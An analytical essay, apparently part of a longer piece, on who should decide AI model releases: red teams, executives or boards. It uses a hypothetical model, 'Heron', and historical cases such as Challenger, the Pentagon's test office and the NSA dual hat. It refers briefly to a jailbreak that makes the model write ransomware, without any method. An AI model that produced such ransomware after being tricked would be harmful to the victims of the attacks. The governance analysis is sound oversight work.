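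Stix and colleagues proposed two new bodies to govern this earlier stage. An Internal Deployment Team, drawn from technical and governance staff, would test a model before anyone else in the company used it, put access limits in place, and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report, consult outside experts if unsure, and make the final decision. If the board approved the model, it would also write the rules on who could use it and for what. The company could appoint independent experts to the board, or government officials could eventually sit on it.

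Heron's programmers would therefore have to wait for the board before using the model on their own code. The board might let the security staff have the model first and keep it from the sales department. After that, Stix and colleagues want the board to review how staff use the model and to ask the team for new test results as the model changes.

The proposal separates the release decision from testing, but it leaves testing and fixing with the same team, so the team that set up the access limits also reports on whether they work. The board can order an outside assessment, which would help if it did so routinely and not only when it already had doubts.

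Stix and colleagues concede that the board has another weakness, since its value depends on whether others can overrule or disband it. They point to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A company that appoints its overseers can usually find a way to replace them, whatever the oversight document says about final decisions.

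### Testing the argument

All these schemes rest on much the same argument. People who decide on a release bargain over the findings, so they shouldn't also write them. Testers see a model's dangers but not its benefits. And when something goes wrong, somebody has to answer for it, so the decision needs one named owner.

The worry about bargaining is well founded. If Heron's red-teamer could also approve the release, the sales director would have good reason to lobby her, and they would soon be discussing whether the finding was really "High". If she only reports, she can refer him to the chief executive.

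But the pressure to change a finding remains when someone else decides. A chief executive who has to sign off on a "High" risk would rather sign off on a "Medium" one, and may ask for the lower rating. This pressure is greatest where a rule ties the outcome to the finding. Whoever judges that an OpenAI model has reached High, and so needs safeguards, has already made part of the release decision. Separating the jobs protects a finding best if the decider can't edit it and has a real choice about how to respond. The second condition is hard to reconcile with safety frameworks, which companies write partly to limit that choice.

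The point about benefits is true of most red teams, and it matters because NIST calls balancing security against the organisation's needs "paramount" in an approval decision. But the company could fix much of this problem by giving the red team the same business case it gives the chief executive.

The chief executive's view is lopsided too. She hears from customers every day, but may read about the victims of a ransomware attack only in a paragraph of the red team's report. So the red team's lopsided view is a fair reason not to let it decide alone, but a much weaker reason to think that an executive will strike a better balance.

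NIST and Schuett agree that a risk should have a single owner, because if two people are responsible for it, each can believe that the other has dealt with it. But this doesn't settle who the owner should be. A head of red-teaming could sign off on a release, and it would be just as clear afterwards who was responsible.

The better reason to choose the chief executive is that she controls the money and the staff. She can postpone the launch, pay for a stronger filter or withdraw the model from customers. Someone who had to answer for Heron but couldn't do those things would be a scapegoat. Signing the form also has to have consequences for the signer. A chief executive who accepts the risk of Heron's ransomware has little to fear from signing if nobody outside her office will ever read the document.

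### A rule made for fraud

A critic could object that separation of duties was designed for a different purpose, which is to stop fraud. The guidance on AC-5 refers to abuse of privileges and "malevolent activity without collusion". Nobody seriously expects a red-teamer to approve a dangerous model for personal gain. She is more likely to approve one by mistake, or after repeated pressure from the people around her.

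Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is a partial reply, because it covers accidents as well as deception. But a second key-holder can catch an honest mistake only by checking separately. A clerk who pays an invoice can compare it with a delivery note that somebody else wrote, whereas a chief executive can't check the red team's report by repeating the attack on Heron.

If a red team misses one dangerous model in ten, a second team that is equally good and makes independent mistakes would reduce the misses to one in a hundred. An executive who relies entirely on the first team's report catches none of the models the team missed, and she may add mistakes by dismissing a correct warning. The protection against error comes from the second test, which a company can run whether or not the testers decide on release.

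The doctrine is more useful after release. Jailbreaks improve, and under the federal procedure the assessor keeps testing while the official reconsiders the approval. Suppose the red-teamer herself approved Heron in March, when the ransomware trick worked once in fifty tries, and by June it works once in three. If she reports this, she also shows that her own decision now looks bad. Even an honest tester might delay because of that, or run the test a few more times first. A tester who never approved anything has less to defend, though she still has her March report to defend.

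### The Pentagon's test office

The US military has run a version of this arrangement for four decades. In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, amid complaints that the armed services were judging weapons they themselves wanted to buy. The director oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions, with the kind of troops who would use them in combat, and has no part in buying them.

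Title 10 of the US Code, as it stood in 2025, gave the director a good deal of control over the evidence. The director had to approve the plan before operational tests of a major weapon could begin, and afterwards had to report whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon was effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon could not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production, the early, limited phase of manufacture, until the defense secretary and the defense committees in Congress had that report. Congress received the same text as the secretary, who could add comments.

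The director has no veto over production. If the director reports that a missile often misses, the Pentagon can still buy it in bulk, but Congress will know about the finding. Even so, the director is in a stronger position than NIST's assessor, who needs the decider's approval for a test plan and whose report may go only to the decider. Full production also can't start until the director has reported, whereas OpenAI's leadership can decide without waiting for its advisory group.

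Heron's maker could copy the rule fairly easily. It could go ahead with the trial at 200 companies, but it would have to delay general release until the board had the red team's full report, with any comments from the chief executive attached. The red team would design its own tests but still couldn't block the release, and the chief executive couldn't keep the report from the board.

An AI version of the Pentagon's rule would also share its flaw of applying late, after a great deal can already have been done. When the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had already delivered about a thousand of them. An AI company could get around its own version by opening a model to millions of people and calling it a preview. The rule would need to limit the number of users or what the model could do for them, because a company can use a word like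 "trial" very loosely.

The office's strength also depends on its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 46 people, about half the previous number, and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have been redundant, but the director kept the same legal duties with far fewer people to watch the tests and write the reports.

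Hegseth, who was one of the people the reports were written for, did this without vetoing a report or changing the law. A chief executive tired of her red team's findings could do the same in an ordinary budget round.

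## The view that red teams should be able to stop a release

If a red team can only report its findings, a chief executive can leave its budget intact, read the report and release the model anyway. Suppose Heron's launch event is on Thursday, and on Monday the red-teamer confirms that the backup-software trick still works once in fifty tries. A delay would mean cancelling the event and perhaps letting a rival go first, while ignoring the report would have no consequences for the chief executive that week.

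The main argument for letting red teams stop a release is that managers who can ignore a finding without consequence will tend to do so when a launch date is near. Some staff at AI companies say this has already happened. If the red team can stop the release, the chief executive has to either get the flaw fixed or convince the team that the remaining risk is small.

### The night before Challenger

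The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after NASA launched it on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the argument that engineers and managers had about those seals the night before the launch.

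Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, spoke by telephone with NASA managers that evening. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time, and the coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). The seals were made of rubber, which hardens in the cold and takes longer to seal a gap. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with seals colder than 53°F, and Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against their advice.

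For a short time this worked as a veto. George Hardy, the deputy head of engineering at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol's managers then asked to talk privately, and did so for about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund gave way, and Kilminster returned to the call and recommended launching.

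Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That night he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, which they couldn't do. Boisjoly had no figures for how much worse the seals would perform in such cold. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

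Thiokol could veto the launch, but it was in a weak position to do so because it depended on NASA for business. The engineers who understood the problem couldn't use the veto themselves, and Boisjoly didn't think they should. He testified that managers had every right to hear an engineer out and then decide.

The case also gives some support to the view that red teams should only report. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection. Stanley Reinartz, a manager at Marshall, had decided not to tell the officials above him. The launch director said he would not have launched in such cold if he had known of the 53°F limit. A full report to the senior officials might have saved the crew without any veto.

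NASA also had a formal block on launches, and it failed too. In July 1985, after inspectors found seal damage from an earlier flight, the agency placed a constraint on future launches. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, both imposed the constraint and waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. The top launch officials did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The power to stop a launch or a release does little if the person who holds it can also waive the block without others knowing and is responsible for keeping the project on schedule.

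### Columbia and the technical authority

On 1 February 2003 another shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers did not try to get them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that shuttle safety staff still lacked independence and authority, although it had expected a far more vigorous safety organisation than the one Challenger's investigators had criticised. It therefore called for an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them, but not for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte in a report by Warwick for FlightGlobal.

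NASA later extended the idea beyond the shuttle. Rules that took effect in August 2021, with a listed end date of August 2026, divide authority between programme managers and technical authorities. Programme managers control the budget and schedule. Technical authorities, who are specialists in engineering, safety or health, are responsible for technical standards and decide on requests to depart from them. Their funding doesn't come from the programme, and managers at their own NASA centre sign their performance appraisals. But the separation is incomplete, because the programme manager must agree to the appointment of the programme's engineering authority.

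If a safety risk remains after all the repairs, the relevant technical authority must formally agree, on the technical merits, before the work goes ahead. The programme manager must formally accept the risk. If the risk is to people, they must also consent, directly or through a spokesperson. An AI company could copy the first two requirements fairly easily, but the third is much harder because the hospitals that Heron's ransomware might hit don't know that anyone is taking a risk with them.

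A technical authority's refusal can be overruled. NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, written for an earlier version of the rules, described a technical authority's direction on its own requirements as binding on the programme, but the programme could ask for a review higher up. Under the 2021 rules, a dispute goes up through successive levels of managers and technical authorities until it is resolved, with a final appeal to the head of NASA. It should be resolved before the work goes ahead "whenever possible". Otherwise the programme manager may proceed at risk while the dispute continues, as long as the next level up knows. This is reasonable when engineers are building a part that they can replace later, but it would make an objection to a rocket launch or the publication of a model's weights nearly worthless, because neither can be undone.

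Other staff can use a procedure called formal dissent. NASA (2023) describes this as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is against the agency's interests and important enough for higher managers to review promptly. The dissenter takes the disagreement to managers at least two levels above the original decision. If there is time, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. Managers send their decision to the dissenter and file it in the programme's records. The dissenter can appeal, up to the head of NASA.

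The two-level rule addresses one of the failures before Challenger. Under it, a dissent from a decision at Mulloy's level would have had to go to officials well above him, and Reinartz could not have kept it within Marshall. But the rule applies only after somebody dissents, and when Reinartz asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed with the launch, nobody spoke.

These rules have not freed NASA from schedule pressure. In June 2024 it sent two astronauts to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which lost manoeuvrability as it approached the station. In February 2026 NASA put the flight in its most serious class of mishap and acknowledged that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to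 "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026). He also said that witnesses routinely believed the programme's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched" (The Space Review).

NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned later on a SpaceX craft. The Space Review reported that officials called the decision unanimous, although Isaacman later said the arguments about it had descended into unprofessional conduct. One flight can't show whether technical authorities make NASA safer overall, but it suggests a limit to what they can do. The managers and the technical authorities answer to the same leadership, and if that leadership badly wants a launch, appealing to it may not help.

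### Stop-work authority in industry

On oil rigs, building sites and factory floors, any worker can often stop the work. In 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers, US regulators required stop-work authority in offshore oil and gas. Anyone on a rig could halt a job or refuse a task if they saw an imminent danger of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Whoever received the order had to comply at once. Work could resume only when the person with ultimate authority over work on the rig determined that the danger was absent or had passed. That person had to record the decision in writing.

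The regulators also required companies to train workers to use this power and to let them use it without fear of reprisal. US workplace law more generally forbids employers from punishing workers for safety complaints, but a worker who is punished has only 30 days to complain to the federal safety agency.

Under this arrangement, a worker can stop a job without proving that the rig will explode, and the manager then has to show that it is safe to continue. Lund was used to that burden of proof, but it was reversed on the night before the Challenger launch. OpenAI's rule for its automated monitors puts the burden in the same place as the rig workers' arrangement.

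People who have the right to stop something may not use it. Company policy allowed workers on the Deepwater Horizon to stop a job, yet the crew carried on after a pressure test gave alarming readings. A junior worker may find it very hard to halt work on a whole rig, even when the policy allows it.

Stop-work authority also doesn't suit a whole release decision. A needless stop on a rig may delay work by a few hours, while a needless block could delay Heron's release by weeks. If each of several thousand employees could block the release for that long, somebody probably would. A company could let any red-teamer pause a release for, say, 48 hours, and reserve longer blocks for the head of the red team.

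### A calculation of the deciders' incentives

Even people who agree about the danger can disagree about a release, because they don't feel its benefits and harms equally. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, L the loss if it causes serious harm, and p the chance of that harm. (L here is the size of a loss, and not Kaur's ratio.) Let b be the share of the benefit that the decider feels, and h the share of the loss. The decider releases the model if

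b × B > p × h × L

or, put another way, if p is below (b × B) ÷ (h × L).

Suppose the benefit, B, is 100 and the loss, L, is 1,000. Someone who felt all of the benefit and all of the loss would accept up to a 10% chance of harm. An executive might feel all of the benefit, in revenue and reputation, but only a quarter of the loss, because most of it falls on strangers. Her limit is 100 ÷ 250, or 40%. A tester might get a tenth of the credit for a successful launch but feel all of the loss from a disaster she failed to prevent. Her limit is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%.

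| Who decides | b | h | Limit on p | If p is 5% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who feels everything | 1 | 1 | 10% | Release | Block |
| Executive | 1 | 0.25 | 40% | Release | Release |
| Tester | 0.1 | 1 | 1% | Block | Block |
| Executive and tester must agree | | | 1% | Block | Block |

At a 5% chance of harm, the expected loss is 50 and the benefit is 100, so the model is worth releasing. The executive releases it because she feels a benefit of 100 and an expected loss of only 12.5. The tester feels a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 50, so he blocks it. At 20%, the expected loss rises to 200 and releasing the model is a mistake. The tester blocks it again, but the executive feels an expected loss of only 50 and releases it.

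If both must agree to a release, p has to be below both 40% and 1%, so the stricter limit applies. The executive's signature then makes no difference, because she would approve anything the tester lets through. With these numbers, a tester who can only stop a release has as much control as one who decides alone. The two powers would differ if the executive had her own reasons to hold a model back, for instance because it would lose money.

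Compared with leaving the decision to the executive, the tester's veto gives up a net benefit of 50 on each model with a 5% chance of harm and avoids a net loss of 100 on each model with a 20% chance. If a company had only these two sorts of model, the veto would do more good than harm as long as there were fewer than two of the safer sort for each of the more dangerous sort. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real proportions, but the example shows that the case for a veto depends on how often companies are tempted to release models they shouldn't, as well as how bad the harm would be.

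### Caution, concealment and softened findings

The calculation gives serious support to the charge of excess caution, but it overstates the loss from a veto by assuming that a blocked model is never released. Suppose the company spends three weeks on a repair that reduces the chance of harm from 5% to 0.5%, and the delay reduces the benefit from 100 to 90. Releasing the model at once would be worth 100 − 50 = 50 on average, compared with 90 − 5 = 85 after the repair, and the tester would now approve the release. The charge of excess caution is much stronger when no repair is available, which is common with AI systems.

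A company could also try to make the tester less cautious by giving her a larger share of the benefit. If half her bonus depended on successful launches, b might rise to 0.5 and her limit to 5%. But she would then feel more of the launch pressure that the veto is supposed to resist. It seems safer to restrict the veto to a short list of severe harms, so that an overcautious tester can't block Heron over minor problems such as rude poems.

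Builders may also hide problems from someone who can stop a release. An engineer who notices something odd about Heron might mention it to a red-teamer who only writes reports, but keep quiet if speaking up could delay his team's launch. NASA had a related problem before the Challenger accident. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, told the commission that the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly. His office therefore never got the anomaly reports that might have alerted him. The booster project may not have meant to deceive anyone, since people can easily come to regard damage they have seen before as normal.

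The remedy is to give the red team its own access to the model, the training records and the error logs, so that it depends less on what builders volunteer. The power to stop a release helps here, because the team can block the release until it gets that access, whereas a team that only reports has to ask for it. A team with this power would probably still lose some of the casual tips that colleagues give to people they don't fear.

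Red-teamers may also soften their own findings. They are more tempted to write "Medium" if a "High" automatically blocks their colleagues from releasing Heron. Thiokol changed its advice in this way about half an hour after that advice had become an obstacle to the Challenger launch.

A company can reduce the temptation by having different people rate findings and veto releases. NASA's working engineers do the detailed analysis and raise concerns, but they don't hold technical authority. Similarly, the red-teamer could grade and file the finding, and the head of the red team could then decide whether to block the release. The chief executive would still pressure somebody, but the argument would be about whether to release the model, not about what the red-teamer saw.

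### Final and overridable vetoes

If the red team's veto is final, Heron stays unreleased until the team changes its mind. This is the strongest protection against an executive who is determined to launch, but it also leads her to direct all her pressure at the person who holds the veto. Hardy gave Thiokol a final veto in practice when he said he would not launch over its objection, so the launch could go ahead only if Thiokol withdrew it. After Thiokol did, Marshall's director heard that people had raised a concern and resolved it, and he saw a signed recommendation to launch.

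With an overridable veto, a named superior can release the model over the red team's objection, but only in writing. The objection stays on the record as the team wrote it. If NASA had worked this way in 1986, a manager who wanted to launch would have had to sign a statement that he was rejecting the advice of the boosters' engineers, and Hardy, at least, had already said he wouldn't go against that advice.

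Requiring a signature can also change the calculation. Suppose the executive can override the tester, and having to sign her override of a written warning raises her share of the loss, h, from 0.25 to 0.6. Her limit falls from 40% to about 17%. She would still override the tester at 5%, where the release is worthwhile, but no longer at 20%, where it isn't. If nobody else will read the signed document, h stays at 0.25 and she overrides the tester in both cases.

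Overrides can also become a habit, as Mulloy's six waivers did. The person who signs an override should therefore not be the one whose project is waiting to launch. Microsoft's security review, for example, sends unresolved disputes over a product to senior executives. If the chief executive wants to release Heron, only the board should be able to override the red team, and it should have to do so before the launch.

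Which kind of veto is better depends partly on whether the company can undo the release. An overridable veto seems enough for the trial with 200 companies, while a final one is easier to justify for publishing the weights.

Whoever holds either kind of veto needs some protection. A chief executive who can replace the head of the red team in the week before a launch can get around even a final veto without having to write down why.

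## The view that one leader should hold both roles: the NSA and Cyber Command

A company could end the conflict between its chief executive and its red team by having one person both run the attacks on Heron and decide whether to release it. No executive could then leave her report unread or keep pressing her until she withdrew an objection.

The longest-running argument about combining two such jobs concerns the US government. Since 2010 one military officer has led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, and Cyber Command, which fights in computer networks. Officials call this arrangement a dual hat. The dispute is about espionage and war, and nobody involved appears to have applied their arguments to AI companies, so any lesson for Heron's maker is an inference.

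### A spy agency and a military command

The NSA has collected intelligence on foreign targets since 1952 and oversees the security of the government's most sensitive computer systems. Cyber Command defends the military's networks and attacks enemy networks when ordered to. If the NSA gets into a foreign general's server, it copies his email and tries to leave no trace. Cyber Command might use the same access to wipe the server.

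The NSA and Cyber Command work under different parts of US law. *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* (Di Pane, 2019) explains that Title 50 of the US Code lets the NSA gather intelligence but not destroy an adversary's data or damage its network. Those actions fall under Title 10, which governs the armed forces. The NSA may still lend its intelligence, technology and people to a Title 10 operation. Many employees have worked for both organizations, and they called the move from spying to a military operation "flipping their hat."

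The president put the NSA's director in charge of the new Cyber Command in 2010 to get it running quickly, according to *The Evolution of CYBERCOM* (2017), a summary by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Cyber Command depended on the NSA's staff, networks and intelligence, and moved in beside it at Fort Meade, Maryland. Officials expected the shared leadership to be temporary.

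### The split that never happened

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents that exposed the scale of the agency's surveillance. President Obama appointed a five-member group to review it. The group's report recommended that different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command, and that civilians be eligible to direct the NSA. Before the White House published the report, which contained more than 40 recommendations, it announced that one person would continue to lead both organizations, according to *White House to keep NSA, cyber oversight together* (2013). Critics had warned that this gave one official too much secret power. A White House spokeswoman said that a single leader was the most effective way to accomplish both missions, SecurityWeek reported.

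Obama's defense secretary and intelligence director later pushed to split the roles anyway. Senator John McCain vowed to block the split, and in the defence act for 2017 Congress prohibited it until Cyber Command had its own networks, adequate tools, trained staff and systems for directing operations, and its teams had reached full capability. The teams reached full capability in May 2018, the same month that Cyber Command became a full combatant command instead of part of another one.

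In late 2020, after the election, officials in the first Trump administration drew up another plan to separate the posts, but it failed after members of Congress immediately objected. A 2022 review under President Biden found "substantial benefits" in keeping one leader, according to Paul Nakasone, who held both posts at the time. In 2024 Donald Trump's transition advisers again considered separating them. The idea also appeared in Project 2025, a set of conservative policy plans led by the Heritage Foundation, although Di Pane had argued for keeping the dual hat in a Heritage report five years earlier.

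In April 2025 Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts, without explanation. Axios' *How firing the NSA leader could lead to Cyber Command's split* reported that experts thought this would make it easier to separate the roles. MeriTalk reported that the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House subcommittee on military cyber issues promised to fight a separation. By about September the administration had given up on the idea. Senior officials believed it would take up to three years to dissolve the arrangement and three more to reassemble the two organisations, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. The administration doesn't seem to have put the decision in writing, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he reserved the right to revisit it.

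General Joshua Rudd, the next permanent leader, praised the dual hat at his confirmation hearing in January 2026 but promised to keep assessing it, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he’ll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat* (2026). He sounded more settled in April, a month after the Senate confirmed him, when he told senators that the dual hat let him make decisions "at the speed of war" (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*).

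In September Rudd began reorganising the NSA into five centres, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that it was unclear how this would change the agency's relationship with Cyber Command. Nakasone called the overhaul "probably needed" but warned that its success would depend on execution (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

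### Speed, shared staff and one referee

Supporters of the dual hat point out that spying and attacking often need the same access. Suppose the NSA is secretly reading messages on an enemy network, and Cyber Command wants to shut the network down before a raid. If it does, the NSA would lose its source. Two leaders who disagreed might have to take the dispute to the defense secretary and the National Security Council, as Di Pane points out. One leader can settle it the same day. That leader also answers for both missions, and so has more reason to look for a balance than two leaders who each defend their own.

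A hypothetical example shows how delay can eliminate the benefit of an attack. If shutting down the network is worth 100 today and 20 less each day after that, and the lost intelligence is worth 50, an immediate attack has a net gain of 50. After a three-day dispute, the attack is worth only 40, less than the intelligence, so the right decision is to leave the network alone. The government has then lost the full gain of 50 through delay, even though everyone acted sensibly.

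The second argument is that separate leaders could leave both the NSA and Cyber Command short of experts, because staff who now move between the two might have to choose one. A military cyber operator can spend half of a six-year enlistment in training, according to testimony that Di Pane cites, and the government struggles to compete with private salaries. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told Axios that a split could be "disastrous" because the two share so much intelligence. He expected the government to reverse a split eventually, though probably only after an intelligence failure.

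Most of the evidence for these benefits is testimony from people who held the joint post or hoped to. They know the work better than anyone, but they are also describing authority they held or wanted. GAO studied the question in 2017, but Lawfare's *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* cautioned that the study conveyed only the Defense Department's perspective, drawn from internal documents, questionnaires and interviews.

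Supporters can also point to successful operations, such as the joint effort to protect the 2018 US elections from Russian interference. But Cyber Command has always shared its leader with the NSA, so nobody can compare its record under the two arrangements to see whether separate leaders would have done just as well.

### Too much work and too much power

Critics doubt that one person can run two such large organisations. Cyber Command had 133 teams by 2018 and now controls a budget of nearly $4 billion, while the NSA is the largest electronic spy agency in the world. Some Defense Department officials told GAO that such broad responsibilities could make it harder to lead either organisation effectively.

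A leader who holds both roles may also favour one mission. Some officials worried that the NSA would serve Cyber Command ahead of the military's other commands, because its director also runs Cyber Command. People in intelligence complain that Cyber Command hoards the NSA's resources. Others think the arrangement favours the NSA, and that Cyber Command has become too timid to attack because it developed inside a spy agency. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Axios that spies "don't want to get caught", whereas soldiers set out to engage the enemy.

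Favouritism can do as much harm as delay. In the example of the enemy network, a leader who valued intelligence at three times its worth would count the loss as 150 and never attack, and the government would again miss out on a gain of 50. The government would also be less likely to notice, because a single leader may settle the matter without anyone above him learning that there was a choice. When two leaders disagree, the one who loses can complain to a superior, who then hears both arguments.

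The objection from 2013 is about power more than efficiency. The NSA can read many private messages, and some people don't want a serving officer to control that ability along with the military's means of attack. A civilian director would partly answer this worry, even if the two bodies kept sharing staff and tools.

Sharing hacking tools makes them more likely to leak, because more people use them. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, which criminals and hostile states then used. Nextgov (2017) reported that WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread across the world that year, exploited one of the leaked flaws. Di Pane argues, though, that the risk comes from how closely the two bodies work together, not from their sharing a leader. If so, appointing a second leader would do little to reduce it.

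Another weakness of the dual role is that removing one person leaves both organisations without a permanent head. After the president dismissed Haugh, an acting leader ran the NSA and Cyber Command for about eleven months. A company that gave one person both the red team and the release decision could likewise lose its chief tester and its decision-maker at once.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

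The US government doesn't leave every conflict between attack and defence to the officer who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. Suppose an NSA analyst discovers a flaw in a popular word processor that its maker doesn't know about. If the government tells the maker, millions of users become safer, including the foreign officials the NSA wants to spy on. If it keeps quiet, the NSA can break in through the flaw, but so can any criminal who finds it.

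Several agencies make this choice together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The White House published the rules in November 2017 as the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. They favour disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

The agency that found the flaw sends the secretariat, which handles the paperwork, a description of the flaw and a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day. Any agency that claims a stake then has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, experts from the agencies involved have seven more business days to look for a compromise.

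If the agencies can't agree on whether to disclose a flaw, the Equities Review Board decides. Its members represent ten departments and agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and the CIA. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency with a stake in the flaw can contest the result before the National Security Council. If the flaw is to be disclosed, the maker should hear within seven business days where possible. Each year, the board reconsiders any flaw kept secret, until the flaw becomes public or no longer matters.

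The NSA may have found the flaw, it is represented on the board through the Defense Department, and, as Inside Privacy noted, it provides the secretariat. If it badly wanted to keep a flaw secret, it could write an alarming description of what the country would lose by disclosing it, and then manage the file. But it can't decide alone. Commerce can object on behalf of software companies, and Homeland Security on behalf of the civilian networks it helps to defend.

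Critics of the process usually object to its secrecy. New America's Open Technology Institute, which campaigns on technology policy, welcomed the 2017 rules but called the process "highly secretive" in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). Outsiders can't check how the board weighed a particular flaw, and WannaCry had given them reason to question such decisions earlier that year. The rules also exempt some flaws, including those that an agency learns of under a confidentiality agreement with a supplier. An agency could therefore avoid the board by buying a hacking tool on the condition that it keeps the details secret.

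Disclosing a flaw can achieve little, even when it is the right decision. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that disclosure works when somebody fixes the flaw urgently, and disappoints when the company doesn't act on the warning.

In the same conversation, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, compared the process to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview to help companies repair their software. He was talking about flaws that an AI model finds in other people's programs, which is a different issue from whether to release a model that is itself flawed.

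Heron's maker could still borrow the procedure. The red team would submit the backup-software trick with a recommendation, and the sales, security and legal departments would have five days to object. A board would vote on any dispute, and a department that lost could appeal to the chief executive. The red team would have a vote on the release but could not decide it alone. The deadlines would stop either side from winning by delay.

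The NSA may want to keep a flaw unfixed in order to exploit it, whereas a red team has no use for ransomware once it has proved that Heron will write it. The main danger on the company's board would be that the red team is outnumbered. If five of the six members have launch targets to meet, they can outvote the red team, and the vote only makes the launch look better on record.

### The NSA's director as a judge of AI models

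Since June 2026, the officer who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command has also had a part in the release of AI models. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then determines which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any licensing requirement, so the director can't block a release. But Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can't opt out of the assessment and may never learn the result.

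The director also leads two organisations that want to use these models. "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already using a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test US military defences, and was evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

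Combining the roles is attractive because professional hackers are good judges of a hacking tool. It also creates a conflict of interest, since a director who wanted early access to a promising model would have a reason to set the threshold low enough to cover it. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the order keeps the test secret and doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

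The NSA's director must consult other officials, who have no vote. One of them is the national cyber director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity. In November the White House chose Jay Clayton, the government's intelligence chief, to fill that post temporarily while the nominee awaited confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). While he holds both jobs, one of the officials meant to give the NSA's director a second opinion will also be the head of US intelligence.

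### Two hats at an AI company

The argument about shared expertise applies fairly well to an AI company. Few people can trick Heron into writing ransomware, and they often know how to make the trick harder.

However, the NSA's own history is a warning against merging whole teams on that basis. About ten years ago it tried to combine its offensive and defensive organisations in a restructuring called NSA21. Matishak reports that current and former officials still regard it as a failure that added bureaucratic confusion. This is only one reorganisation, though, and a red team of twenty people might combine the two kinds of work without trouble.

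The comparison fails because the NSA's job isn't to check whether Cyber Command's weapons are safe enough to use. Both organisations conduct operations, and neither ships a product. They clash because both want to use the same access, and an attack can destroy what the spies were relying on. Heron's red team does have to check whether a model is safe enough to release. A single leader would quickly settle its dispute with the people who want to launch, but only by removing that check.

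The argument for unity of command also favors having the chief executive, rather than the head of the red team, decide whether a model is released. The officer who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command can weigh an attack against the loss of intelligence because he answers for both. The head of a red team answers for finding dangers, but not for customers or revenue. At Heron's maker, the chief executive answers for both safety and the business, and already makes the release decision.

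A supporter could reply that the defense secretary oversees both the NSA and Cyber Command, and that the dual hat exists because he is too removed from their daily work to settle every dispute. A chief executive may also be too busy to settle every dispute between the product and testing teams. In that case, the company would need someone below her to run both. The closest real example is OpenAI's reported merger of safety and research, which puts the testers under the person who leads the builders.

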